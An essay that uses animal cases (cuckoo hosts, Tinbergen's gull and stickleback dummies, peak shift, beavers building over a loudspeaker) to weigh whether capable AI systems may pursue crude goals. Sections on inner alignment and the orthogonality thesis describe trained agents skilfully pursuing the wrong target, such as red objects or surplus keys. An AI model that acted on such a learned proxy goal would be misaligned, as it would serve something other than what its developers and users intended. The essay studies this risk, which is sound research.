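# Capable Pursuit of Narrow Targets in Animals as Evidence about the Goals of AI Systems

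## What an animal pursues and how well it pursues it

The reed warbler, a small European songbird, is a regular host of the common cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the owners to raise the young. According to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999), a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the warblers' own eggs out of the nest, and the pair then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two weeks after it leaves. The cuckoo grows to six times its hosts' weight according to Davies, and to nearly eight times a reed warbler's weight based on the figures in *This Baby Bird Is a Mother’s Nightmare* (Fromme, 2018).

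The warbler parents do this work well. They catch insects, find their way back to a nest hidden in the reeds and keep up with the chick's enormous appetite, but the chick they raise is not a warbler. Biologists have recorded many similar cases, in which an animal skillfully pursues a target that a stranger, or even a dummy, can satisfy. These cases also interest people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), because they want to know what a very capable AI system might pursue. Both groups face the question of whether one can infer from an animal's skill how crude its goals are.

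### Means and ends

An animal's means are the perception, memory, learning and planning by which it reaches an outcome. Its end, or target, is the condition that starts, steers and stops the behaviour, and we infer what that condition is from what satisfies it. An end is crude if a few simple cues satisfy it, even when the thing they normally signal is absent. An animal can have an end in this sense without thinking about it, just as a heating system with a thermostat has an end (a temperature) and very modest means.

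There are three easily confused answers to what a warbler is pursuing. One is reproduction, because natural selection favoured feeding habits that left more descendants. Another is the immediate stimulus the bird responds to, most likely the gape and calls of whatever is in its nest. The third is feeding its young, which is what a person watching would say the bird wants.

The gap between reproduction and the cue is an old theme in evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Mechanisms that selection built over many generations produce an organism's behaviour, and selection cannot adjust that behaviour to each new situation. For example, Tooby and Cosmides think it a mistake to ask how a woman salting her eggs is increasing her fitness. They would ask instead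 what salt preference she inherited and how it matched the supply of salt in the Pleistocene. Where such mechanisms do have goals, Tooby and Cosmides expect ordinary ones such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant".

That last goal is still fairly rich, though. An animal could not care how many descendants it has and still be impossible to fool about which chick is its own. Animals do not pursue fitness, but that alone does not show that their goals are crude.

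In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended describing animals as if they had beliefs and desires, as an interim method that yields testable predictions, and tried it out on the calls of vervet monkeys. But in an ordinary nest, "it wants to feed its young" and "it wants to fill a gaping mouth" predict the same flights. Distinguishing them takes a case like a cuckoo chick in the nest, where the gaping mouth doesn't belong to the bird's own young.

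*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws much the same distinctions for machines. It separates the purpose for which some process selected a system, the goal that the system itself searches for (if any), and the "behavioral objective" that an observer would infer from its behavior. For example, a bottle cap holds water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

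### How to measure each side

There are decent measures of how well an animal pursues a goal. Lee and McShea (2020) offer two in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* and apply them to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. Persistence is how much more likely than chance the creature is to move toward the goal after something knocks it off course. Plasticity concerns the range of starting points. It compares how much the creature's path lengthens as it starts further away with how much a straight path would lengthen. Both are matters of degree, and they seem to be partly independent. An observer has to name the goal before calculating either number, so the scores measure how well a creature pursues that goal but not whether the goal is worth pursuing.

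Detours and memory are also signs that an animal pursues its target well. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017) recount in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* that two early experimenters, Hobhouse and Thorndike, took a successful detour as a sign that innate mechanisms alone did not govern the action, since otherwise the animal would head straight for what it could see. Jumping spiders, whose brains would fit on a pinhead, make that inference seem doubtful. In *Arthropod Intelligence?*, Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) review an experiment with *Portia*, a genus of jumping spider that hunts other spiders. Each test spider stood on a tower from which it could see two displays, one holding lures made from prey spiders and the other holding dead leaves. To reach the lures without getting wet, it had to climb down, walk directly away from them and pick the right one of two walkways.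 The experimenters removed the lures and leaves once the spider had left the tower, so it had to remember where the lures had been. In total, 251 spiders chose the correct path and 15 the wrong one. Cross and colleagues call the ability innate as well as flexible because no spider had met the apparatus before and each had only one trial.

The cuckoo's hosts can learn, which people usually take as the mark of a sophisticated animal. They learn what their own eggs look like and throw out eggs that differ. Yet Davies notes that these same hosts never reject the cuckoo chick. It therefore seems better to speak of how crude a particular goal is than of how crude an animal is.

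It is harder to measure what an animal pursues than how well it pursues it. One method is to offer the animal a dummy of its usual target, remove features one at a time and find the smallest set that still gets the full response. The fewer features the animal needs, the cruder its goal. Another method is to remove the benefit the behaviour normally brings and see whether the behaviour continues.

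Psychologists have used a tidy version of the second method, called outcome devaluation, since the 1980s. The most common form, according to the review *Place vs. Response Learning*, is to pair a food reward with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. If a rat keeps performing the learned behaviour afterwards, psychologists class the behaviour as a habit, and if the rat stops, they class it as goal-directed. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) used a gentler procedure. Mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a nutrition drink. The experimenters then let them fill up for 45 minutes on either that flavour or a different one, and counted lever presses while the lever delivered nothing. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other one.

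Applying this test to instincts requires care. A mouse that passes it is tracking an outcome, but that outcome is a flavoured drink, which is only a cue to nourishment. The mouse can also feel that it is full, whereas a warbler has no comparable signal that the chick in front of it carries none of its genes. The warbler might therefore persist because its goal is crude or because it mistakes the chick for its own. Deciding between these explanations requires separate evidence.

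### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known claim that skill and goals can vary separately is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so the thesis does not depend on whether a fully rational being would see that some goals are foolish.

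*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a short argument that how well a mind can pursue a goal doesn't depend on what the goal is. A person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family can work out how to make a great many of them, and doesn't quit when they notice that cubes are dull. A mind that pursued cubes for their own sake could use the same reasoning to make them.

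Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not be able to hold very complex motivations, because these take memory and processing power, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent. The memory constraint does not prevent a highly intelligent system from having simple goals, which is the combination at issue here.

Bostrom's thesis concerns what is possible. He states in a footnote that it does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligent system some chosen goal, and according to the supplement, it also does not bear on which preferences a given way of growing AIs will tend to instil. Someone could therefore accept the thesis and still expect clever creatures to have sophisticated ends nearly always. The empirical claim that skill is a poor guide to ends in the minds evolution or training actually produces needs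 separate support. Animals are most useful as evidence about this empirical claim, because the logical claim would hold even without examples from animals.

### Inner alignment

Among AI researchers the worry about acquired goals goes by the name of inner alignment. In plain words, a trained system may come to pursue something other than what its training rewarded, because the two agreed on every case that came up in training. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term, illustrate it with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns a reward for reaching a door, and all the doors happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards. Put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, and it may navigate expertly to the wrong thing. (Outer alignment is the separate problem of whether the reward captured what the designers intended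 to begin with.)

They reserve the strict sense of the term for systems that themselves search through possible plans and judge them against an internal objective. They think humans do this, but that most organisms, such as plants, only follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance. It isn't known whether a warbler searches in this way, but the looser sense of the term, in which any trained system can acquire the wrong target, covers it either way.

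The animal comparison is still a standard way to teach inner alignment. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the example of humans, whom evolution "optimized" for leaving offspring but who act on objectives such as pleasure, love and curiosity. Those objectives correlated with having more offspring in the environment where humans evolved. Now people use contraception, and the taste for sweet food that once led them to scarce nutrition makes them overweight.

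Greater ability does not correct a wrong target, and can make matters worse. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. If the predictions improve while the scoring stays biased, the system pursues the wrong thing more competently. They also describe an agent that had to collect keys to open boxes. Keys were scarce during training. When the testers supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys, even though it had no use for most of them.

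### Three views and their predictions about animals

On the independence view, we can infer little about how crude an animal's goals are from how skilfully it pursues them. If so, dummies should work about as well on clever species as on dull ones when similar behaviours are compared. Even the cleverest animals should have some goals that two or three cues satisfy, though their intelligence would affect how they reach the dummy.

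On the refinement view, animals' goals become richer and harder to exploit as animals get better at pursuing them. This is plausible because what an animal can pursue depends partly on what it can represent. An animal that cannot tell its own chick from another's, for example, cannot make "my own chick" its target. If the view is right, dummies should need more features to fool cleverer species, and experienced individuals should stop responding once the benefit has gone. If a painted stick fooled a clever species as easily as it fools a gull, that would be some evidence against the view.

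The incoherence view is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of any single goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, proposed it in a blog post. To test it, he had one group of colleagues rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group rank the same 60 by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as smarter were also ranked as less coherent. The evidence is thin because only eleven people did the ranking, and they disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but harder for us to follow. If the view is right, clever species should respond to dummies inconsistently from one occasion to the next, while simple species should respond the same way every time.

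A later study put numbers on the idea, for AI models only. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times over and split their errors in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same between attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so 0 means a model always fails in the same way and 1 means its failures have no pattern. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. A warbler that feeds every cuckoo chick it hatches would score close to 0 because it makes the same mistake each time.

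One objection in the discussion around a critical post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* (2026), is that Sohl-Dickstein's survey question conflated at least two notions of coherence. The distinction matters for animals because a creature with ten crude goals, each of which it pursues reliably when the right cue appears, would look incoherent to anyone trying to explain its whole life by a single goal, yet a parasite could still exploit all ten.

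### The argument from animals to AI

The reasoning that leads from warblers to AI systems has four steps:

1. Animals combine skilled means with crude ends.
2. They do so because of the way natural selection shaped them.
3. The training of AI systems resembles natural selection in the relevant respect.
4. So capable AI systems may have crude ends.

The second step is easy to overlook. If small brains explain the crudeness, and the shaping process does not, then the crudeness is no evidence about a system with an enormous capacity to represent the world. The third step draws the most criticism. Hubinger and colleagues themselves called their comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

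One clear animal case and a loose resemblance are probably enough to show that capable AI systems may have crude ends. Showing that they usually have them would require knowing how crudeness varies with capability, and the three views disagree about that. If the refinement view is right, the warbler is a poor guide to anything much cleverer. If the incoherence view is right, the most capable systems will go wrong fairly often, but seldom by steadily pursuing the wrong target.

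A goal can also be wrong without being crude. According to *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares, who are very worried about AI, expect training to produce preferences that are "complex, weird, and unintended", and a complex preference is nearly the opposite of a crude one. The human taste for sweetness is crude, since a sweetener with no calories satisfies it. Love and curiosity also differ from what evolution selected for, but it is much less obvious that a few simple cues would satisfy them.

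## How simple cues trigger behaviour, and why exaggerated cues work better

In the 1930s, the zoologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen tested birds and fish with dummies, and most accounts of instinct still begin with the model they drew from the results.

In the model, an animal meets a sign stimulus, the small set of features that triggers an instinctive response. A mechanism in its nervous system, which Lorenz and Tinbergen named the innate releasing mechanism, responds only to those features and sets off the response, often a movement that looks much the same every time. Tinbergen (1948) wrote in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that each instinctive reaction has its own releasing mechanism, so an animal may respond to different features of the same object at different moments. A female stickleback, for example, follows a male to his nest because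 he is red underneath. Once inside, she lays her eggs when he prods her with his snout, and she lays just as well if an experimenter takes him away and prods her with a glass rod.

The usual textbook example is egg rolling in the greylag goose, which Lorenz and Tinbergen described in 1938. A goose that sees an egg outside its nest reaches its bill over the egg and rolls it back in. Dewey (2007) points out that once the movement begins, it runs to completion. Lorenz found that a gigantic egg also triggered it. This was an early example of a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated or artificial stimulus that gets a stronger response than the natural one.

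The goose will retrieve something egg-shaped, even though it looks as if it wants its own egg back. Tinbergen reports that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate all sorts of objects, as long as they are rounded.

### What the animal ignores

Tinbergen's best evidence came from male sticklebacks, which turn red underneath in spring and drive other males out of their territories. When he put models into more than 20 territories, the males attacked crude models with red undersides much more fiercely than lifelike ones without red. A red back was far less effective than a red belly at provoking attacks. A male that had never seen another stickleback reacted to the models in the same way. The ornithologist David Lack got a similar result with robins, which attacked a bundle of red breast feathers and ignored a stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

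Animals can respond to simple cues even when they are able to perceive more. Tinbergen long believed that the grayling butterfly was colour-blind, because the males chase paper butterflies of every colour equally readily. But graylings strongly prefer yellow and blue when they look for food, so they can see colour but don't use it when chasing mates. Similarly, a hen runs to help a chick whose distress call she hears from behind a screen, but does nothing about a chick she can see struggling under a glass dome. These cases slightly favour the independence view, since an animal can have a perceptual ability that it doesn't use in pursuing one of its ends.

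The cues are few, but some are not trivial to detect. Lorenz and Tinbergen made a cardboard bird with a short projection at one end and a long one at the other, and sailed it over turkey chicks. When the short end led, the shape resembled a hawk and the chicks fled or crouched. When the long end led, it resembled a goose and they took little notice. The cue was therefore a relation between the shape and its direction of travel. In 1961, however, the ethologist Wolfgang Schleidt found that inexperienced turkeys reacted most strongly to whichever shape they had seen less often, so the birds probably get used to common shapes rather than hatching with the ability to recognise a hawk.

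Several crude tests in sequence can also make an animal choosier than any one of them would. The digger wasp *Philanthus* hunts honeybees. It will stop and hover downwind of any moving object of about the right size, even a stick hanging from a thread, but it pounces only if the object smells of honeybee. Tinbergen's group scented sticks by shaking them with dead bees. Wasps seized these sticks but didn't sting them, probably because stinging also requires the right feel.

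Experience can narrow the range of cues that trigger a behaviour. Tinbergen describes work by Alfred Seitz on a cichlid, a tropical freshwater fish. A male that had grown up alone would court a silvery ball, while males with normal experience never courted a model, even an accurate one. Both kinds of male would fight the same crude dummies. Learning had refined the male's goal in courtship but not in fighting, so the courtship result fits the refinement view better than the butterfly does. Results like this also made it hard to sort behaviour into innate and learned. The review *Ethology* (1964) records that many readers took Lorenz to mean that every behaviour must be one or the other, and that critics soon attacked this idea.

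When several sign stimuli act together, their effects roughly add up, which Tinbergen calls heterogeneous summation. A male grayling butterfly is most likely to chase a model that is dark, flutters and passes close by. Tinbergen's group could make males more likely to chase a white, gliding model by either painting it dark or making it flutter, and both changes worked equally well. If a strong form of one feature can make up for the absence of another, an object could in principle trigger the behaviour more effectively than the real thing while looking very little like it.

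### The herring gull chicks

The most famous object of this sort is a red stick. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot on the lower half. A newly hatched chick pecks at the spot, and the parent regurgitates food. The German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe had already shown in the 1930s that the spot matters. He offered four chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its natural red spot and one with the spot painted yellow. According to the counts Tinbergen relays, two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the red spot and 26 times at the other head. Two chicks from an incubator pecked 115 and 32 times, respectively.

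Tinbergen held cardboard heads in front of chicks and counted their pecks. In his first experiment, he kept the bill yellow and varied the colour and position of a patch. In 1950, he and Albert Perdeck published a much larger series in which they also varied the bill's shape. According to Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, some unnatural models, such as one with a long narrow bill, got more pecks than an ordinary head. A slender, pointed red rod with three white bands near the tip got the most pecks. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically.

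Textbooks simplify the story of the red spot. In Tinbergen's original experiment, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen attributed this to a mistake in his method. He had presented the red-patched model more often than any other and thought the chicks had grown tired of it, so he adjusted the figures. When he moved from Leiden to Oxford, he left behind some of his models and data sheets, which eventually reached the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, recounts that he noticed discrepancies between the sheets and the published results.

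He was open about the correction at first. By the time of his books of 1951 and 1953, he had stopped mentioning it and presented the result as if it came from unmodified data, according to a news account reposted on the photo journal *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*. He also came to describe an experiment he had never carried out, in which each model appeared equally often. In the news account, ten Cate describes the change as gradual.

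In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the work with replicas of the models and ran both versions. When they showed red more often than the other colours, as Tinbergen had done, it was not the favourite. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the other models kept the same order. In the first version, the chicks had seen the red model so often that their interest in it fell disproportionately. Tinbergen's guess was right, although his data did not establish it.

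In the replication, chicks still preferred red, but chicks don't need red to peck. Goethe's chicks pecked dozens of times at a bill with no red on it, and Ross-Smith's chicks, of a closely related species, pecked readily at models without a spot. The red spot makes a peck more likely and helps to aim it, so a textbook passage, Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment*, overstates its role by calling it "necessary" for pecking.

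### Why the red rod works

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the red spot looks long and narrow. Ross-Smith tested this on 31 lesser black-backed gull chicks that had hatched in an incubator and had never seen an adult. Each chick saw a cardboard head from the side, a cardboard head from below, and the rod. On average, the chicks pecked 21.7 times in 30 seconds at the rod, 17.1 times at the side view and 16.2 times at the view from below. If the explanation were right, they should have pecked more at the view from below than at the side view, but they did not.

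Ross-Smith then tested the rod's four features. In one experiment, she showed 22 chicks ordinary heads with a single feature of the rod added. In another, she showed 22 different chicks heads with three of the four features. The average number of pecks in 30 seconds was as follows.

| Feature | Ordinary head with this feature added | Head with the other three features but not this one |
|---|---|---|
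| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *Comparison: unaltered head* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Comparison: complete rod* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The stripes increase pecking the most, followed by the red colour. Length and thinness add very little. In the first experiment, the four separate gains over the ordinary head add up to about 11 pecks, and the complete rod gained 10.5, so Tinbergen's rule of summation holds closely.

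In the second experiment, the ordinary head got about twice as many pecks as it had in the first, and the rod's lead over it shrank to two pecks, which chance could easily explain. Ross-Smith thinks that showing the chicks so many attractive models raised their pecking in general, perhaps close to its maximum. Whatever the reason, the size of a supernormal effect seems to depend a good deal on what else the experimenter shows.

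Exaggerating a feature does not always make it more effective. Rods 3 to 4.5 mm thick drew the most pecks, about 18.6, compared with 13.3 for a 1 mm rod and 15.7 for a 12 mm one. The preferred thickness also varies among gulls. Ross-Smith notes that the chicks in Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* favoured a diameter of 9 mm.

The strong effect of white stripes is puzzling because no large gull of this group has white stripes on its bill. The chick may take the rod for food. Worms and small fish are often long, reddish and banded, and parents feed their chicks a lot of this soft food in the first week. This explanation fits an observation by Conover and Miller (1981), cited by Ross-Smith, that ring-billed gull chicks gave their begging calls in front of lifelike heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. Alternatively,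 the preference may be an accident of how the chick's visual system works. Ross-Smith found some support for the food explanation but could not rule out the second explanation.

The chick's goal depends on what the rod exaggerates. The chick would be begging if the rod were an exaggerated parent, but it is trying to eat if the rod is exaggerated food. In either case, the rod, a painted knitting needle, triggers a stronger response than a parent does.

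Chicks also become more selective with age. Chicks from nests, which already had some experience of their parents, pecked less at a flat cardboard head and more at real heads as they grew heavier. The experiments work best on chicks that have had only a day or two to learn.

### Exaggeration in other species

An egg's features are easy to exaggerate in a dummy. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, decorated about 200 dummy eggs, also made glass, square and giant ones, and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling (University of Groningen, *Baerends' eggs*). In later tests, Baerends and Rudolf Drent let a gull choose between two grey dummies on the rim of its nest. The gulls consistently chose the lighter one, except that they did not reliably prefer pure white.

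The best-known insect case comes from Western Australia, where the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles (*Julodimorpha bakewelli*) trying to mate with beer bottles (*Beetles on the Bottle*, 1983). The bottles were shiny and brown like a female but much larger, and the rows of small bumps near the base resembled the pitted surface of her wing cases. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, two attracted males within half an hour. They saw six males on bottles in all, and the beetles stayed until someone removed them. These few observations show that a bottle is enough to trigger mating attempts, but not that males prefer it to a female, because nobody offered them both side by side.

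Malte Andersson's *Female Choice Selects for Extreme Tail Length in a Widowbird* (1982) compared how well males with different tail lengths attracted females. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tails about half a metre long. Andersson worked with 36 of them in Kenya. He shortened some tails, lengthened others by about 25 cm by gluing on extra feathers, and left the rest at their normal length. Females built more new nests in the territories of the males with lengthened tails than in those of the other males. Unlike a beetle attracted to a bottle, a female widowbird may benefit from her preference, because a male that can grow and carry a long tail may be healthier.

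Animals sometimes respond more strongly to something else in their ordinary surroundings than to the natural stimulus. In *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (1964), chicks pecked less at a model with the plain red bill their parents have when breeding than at one with a black-tipped red bill, the winter pattern. A cuckoo chick's begging calls may work on its hosts partly because they are a stronger stimulus than the calls of the hosts' own young.

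### Peak shift

Psychologists found a similar effect in learned behaviour, and they had a theory that predicted it. Suppose an animal learns that one stimulus brings food and a similar one does not. Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937 that the animal applies what it learns about each stimulus to similar stimuli. Its tendency to respond is greatest at the rewarded stimulus and falls away on both sides, in a curve called a generalization gradient. The unrewarded stimulus produces a gradient of inhibition. The strength of the animal's response to any stimulus is the value of the first gradient at that point minus the value of the second.

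Let x be the position of a stimulus on some scale, such as colour or length, with the rewarded stimulus at x = 0 and the unrewarded one at x = −0.5. If both gradients are bell-shaped and the inhibition is 0.6 times as strong as the attraction, the response is

f(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.6 exp(−(x + 0.5)²/2)

| Stimulus | x | Response f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded in training | −0.5 | 0.28 |
| Rewarded in training | 0 | 0.47 |
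| New, slightly exaggerated | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| New, more exaggerated | 1 | 0.41 |
| New, extreme | 2 | 0.11 |

The animal responds most strongly to a stimulus it has never encountered. Moving from 0 to 0.39 reduces attraction slightly, because the attraction curve is nearly flat at its top, but reduces inhibition more, because the inhibition curve is falling steeply there. Psychologists call this displacement peak shift. Its size depends on how similar the two training stimuli are. With the unrewarded stimulus far away at x = −2, the peak moves only to about 0.13.

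Harley Hanson demonstrated the effect in pigeons in 1959. He rewarded them for pecking when a disc was lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres, and gave nothing when the light had a somewhat longer wavelength. When he later tested them on a range of colours, they pecked most at roughly 540 nanometres, which was further from the unrewarded colour than the rewarded one was. Birds trained only on the rewarded colour pecked most at about 550.

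Spence's formula correctly predicts the direction of the shift, but Hanson's data contradicted it on the amount of responding. In the formula, the peak after training with both stimuli (0.52) is lower than after training with the rewarded stimulus alone (1.0), because the second gradient only subtracts. In Hanson's experiment, the birds trained with both stimuli pecked considerably more at their peak than the others did.

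Another difficulty is intensity. If an animal responds according to how similar a new stimulus is to a familiar one, and nothing is more similar to a stimulus than itself, then with no unrewarded stimulus around every change should weaken the response. Yet a brighter light or a louder sound often strengthens it. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, deal with this by replacing similarity with overlap. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell in a sense organ. To get the overlap between two stimuli a and b, one multiplies the two activations of each cell and adds up the products:

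a·b = Σ aᵢbᵢ

In an eye with two cells, suppose a familiar stimulus activates each cell at 0.5. Its overlap with itself is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. A new stimulus that activates the cells at 0.9 and 0.5 has an overlap with the familiar one of (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7. By this measure, the new stimulus matches the familiar one better than the familiar one matches itself, because the new one activates the first cell more strongly.

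After training with a rewarded stimulus s⁺ and an unrewarded s⁻, the model ranks any new stimulus s by

d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

d rises steadily along a straight line from s⁻ to s⁺ and continues to rise beyond s⁺. Ghirlanda and Enquist compare this with an experiment in which one group of rats learned to respond to a noise of 78 decibels but not to one of 87, and a second group learned the reverse. Responding kept rising beyond the rewarded noise, towards quieter sounds in the first group and louder sounds in the second. Similarly, the darker a grey model is, the more often male graylings chase it.

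The model predicts a preference with no upper limit, but real preferences usually have one. Gull chicks found rods thicker than 4.5 mm less appealing, and gulls would not accept white eggs. Ghirlanda and Enquist allow for such cases by noting that real animals carry the effects of many experiences, inherited as well as learned, while the model includes only two.

This reasoning applies however the animal acquired its preference. Natural selection could have the same effect as training if ancestors that responded to gull bills got fed and those that pecked at other things wasted their effort. The same pair reviewed the evidence from psychology and ethology in *A Century of Generalization* (2003) and found no difference between peak shift and supernormal responding. Ross-Smith, who cites the review, prefers to see them as ends of a continuum, differing in how much experience contributes. She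 also relays one argument for keeping them separate, that peak shift only exaggerates a feature the animal already knows, whereas a supernormal stimulus may contain something new. For example, moving along a scale from "not a gull" to "gull" would never produce the white stripes on the red rod.

### The early network simulations

Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak (1993), in *Selection of Exaggerated Male Traits by Female Aesthetic Senses*, looked for the same bias in artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of simple connected units. Each network modelled a female bird's recognition system. Its input was a schematic bird drawn on a small grid of cells, and its output was the strength of the female's response. To imitate natural selection, Enquist and Arak randomly changed the connections and kept the networks that were best at responding to long-tailed males of their own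 species while ignoring short-tailed males of another.

The networks evolved to tell the two apart. Enquist and Arak then tested them on new images, and the networks responded more strongly to some exaggerated males than to the males they had evolved to recognize. Enquist and Arak called such biases hidden preferences, because a preference for an overlong tail has no effect until a male with one appears. When they let the images of males change as well, the males evolved more extreme shapes, even though nothing in the simulation made an extreme male a better mate.

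Stefano Ghirlanda and Enquist studied the learned version in *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Stimulus Control* (1998). They trained networks on the same tasks that experimenters had given to animals, then tested them on new stimuli. The networks reproduced the ordinary generalization gradients, peak shift and the effects of intensity.

These results suggest that a preference for exaggerated cues can arise whenever something learns to separate a few examples of one thing from a few examples of another, without anything special about genes or bird brains. The examples determine how to respond to them, but not how to respond to anything else. A rule such as "the longer the tail, the better" fits the training cases perfectly, and a small network can learn it more easily than "a tail of exactly this length". The third step of the argument from animals to AI depends on some resemblance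 between natural selection and training, and these results provide a modest one, since the bias appeared under both simulated selection and training.

The biologists Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford replied to the early simulations in *An Exaggerated Preference for Simple Neural Network Models of Signal Evolution?* (1995), objecting that networks this simple are a poor guide to how real animals recognize signals. A bird has far more neurons than these networks had units, and it moves around, sees a male from many angles and learns from what happens next. A gull chick comes to prefer more realistic heads within days, whereas Enquist and Arak's networks did not learn during their simulated lifetimes.

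The way the researchers set up the problem also contributed to the networks' preference for longer tails. A longer tail covers more cells of the grid, so it puts more activity into the network from the start, much as a brighter light does in the overlap model. The choice of examples mattered at least as much. The males that the networks had to reject had short tails, so the networks could favour longer tails without making mistakes. If the rejected males had had longer tails than the right ones, the networks would probably have preferred tails that were too short. The simulations therefore show how a bias towards exaggeration can arise, but they can't establish that it arose this way in any particular animal. For gulls, nobody knows which objects the ancestors of today's chicks had to avoid pecking.

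The criticism most relevant to AI is that the experiment was so small. The networks had a few dozen units and trained on a handful of stick figures, while an AI system may train on billions of examples. More examples should help, because each one teaches the networks how to respond to another case. If the training had also included males with overlong tails as examples to reject, the networks would probably have stopped preferring them. But this would not have taught them to respond sensibly to a male with oversized wings or white stripes.

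## Skilled behaviour that serves a simple trigger

Pecking, fleeing and chasing are brief actions, so it is not very surprising that a simple cue can trigger them. A long, skilful project that depended on a similar cue would be more surprising. Beavers, digger wasps and jumping spiders all carry out such projects, and biologists have tried to find out what starts and guides them.

### Beavers

A beaver dam holds back enough water to cover the entrance to the beavers' lodge or burrow. In cold regions it also keeps their winter food within reach under the ice. In *My Beaver Colony*, Wilsson (1968) writes that dams are often several feet high and several hundred yards long.

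Besides building dams, beavers clear trails to reach trees, dig canals to float branches too heavy to drag, and weigh down a store of branches with rocks in the deepest part of the pond, as Kennedy, McCreery and colleagues describe in *Environmental cues influence timing and location of construction activity*. One colony had cleared 16,000 metres of trails and canals, according to *Who's Dam Busy?*, an article from the Society for Integrative and Comparative Biology. Beavers build with whatever lies nearby, and people have found road signs, beaver traps and bags of money in their dams.

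Lars Wilsson, a Swedish mammalogist, wanted to know how much of beavers' dam-building is inborn. He reared animals by bottle from a very early age so that they formed social ties with their keeper. From 1959 he and his family lived with beavers that treated them as parents or as members of the group. According to Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*, when he released young beavers into running water, they built nearly perfect dams at the first attempt.

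Wilsson's best-known experiments used a loudspeaker. Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver* recounts that when he played the sound of water running over rocks, the beavers built over the speaker. They stacked mud and sticks against a concrete wall when he buried the speaker in it, and covered the speaker when he put it on flat ground. He also ran a clear, silent pipe through their burrow, so they could see the water escaping, and played the sound somewhere else. The beavers covered the speaker and left the pipe open.

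These results clearly separate a skill from its usual purpose. The beavers built in response to sound without water, but not in response to a visible leak without sound. Popular accounts tend to go beyond these results. Gizmodo says the beavers left the pipe open because they couldn't work out how to plug it, but animals that can seal a concrete wall with mud could presumably have sealed a pipe. It seems more likely that nothing prompted them to try. Mental Floss says they were convinced the speaker was the source of the leak, though the experiment shows only where they put the mud. Practical Engineering's *Are Beavers Actually Good at Dams?* describes the sound as setting off an "automated biological repair loop", which fits repairs better than the building of a new dam.

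Wilsson thought that several conditions had to come together. *Building activity of beavers* (Żurowski, 1992) summarises Wilsson's longer study of 1971. Beavers build most in autumn, and pregnancy and the presence of young make them build more. Water rising into the nest prompts them to build a lodge, and building the lodge activates the impulse to build a dam. On this account, the sound of flowing water strengthens an impulse the beaver already has.

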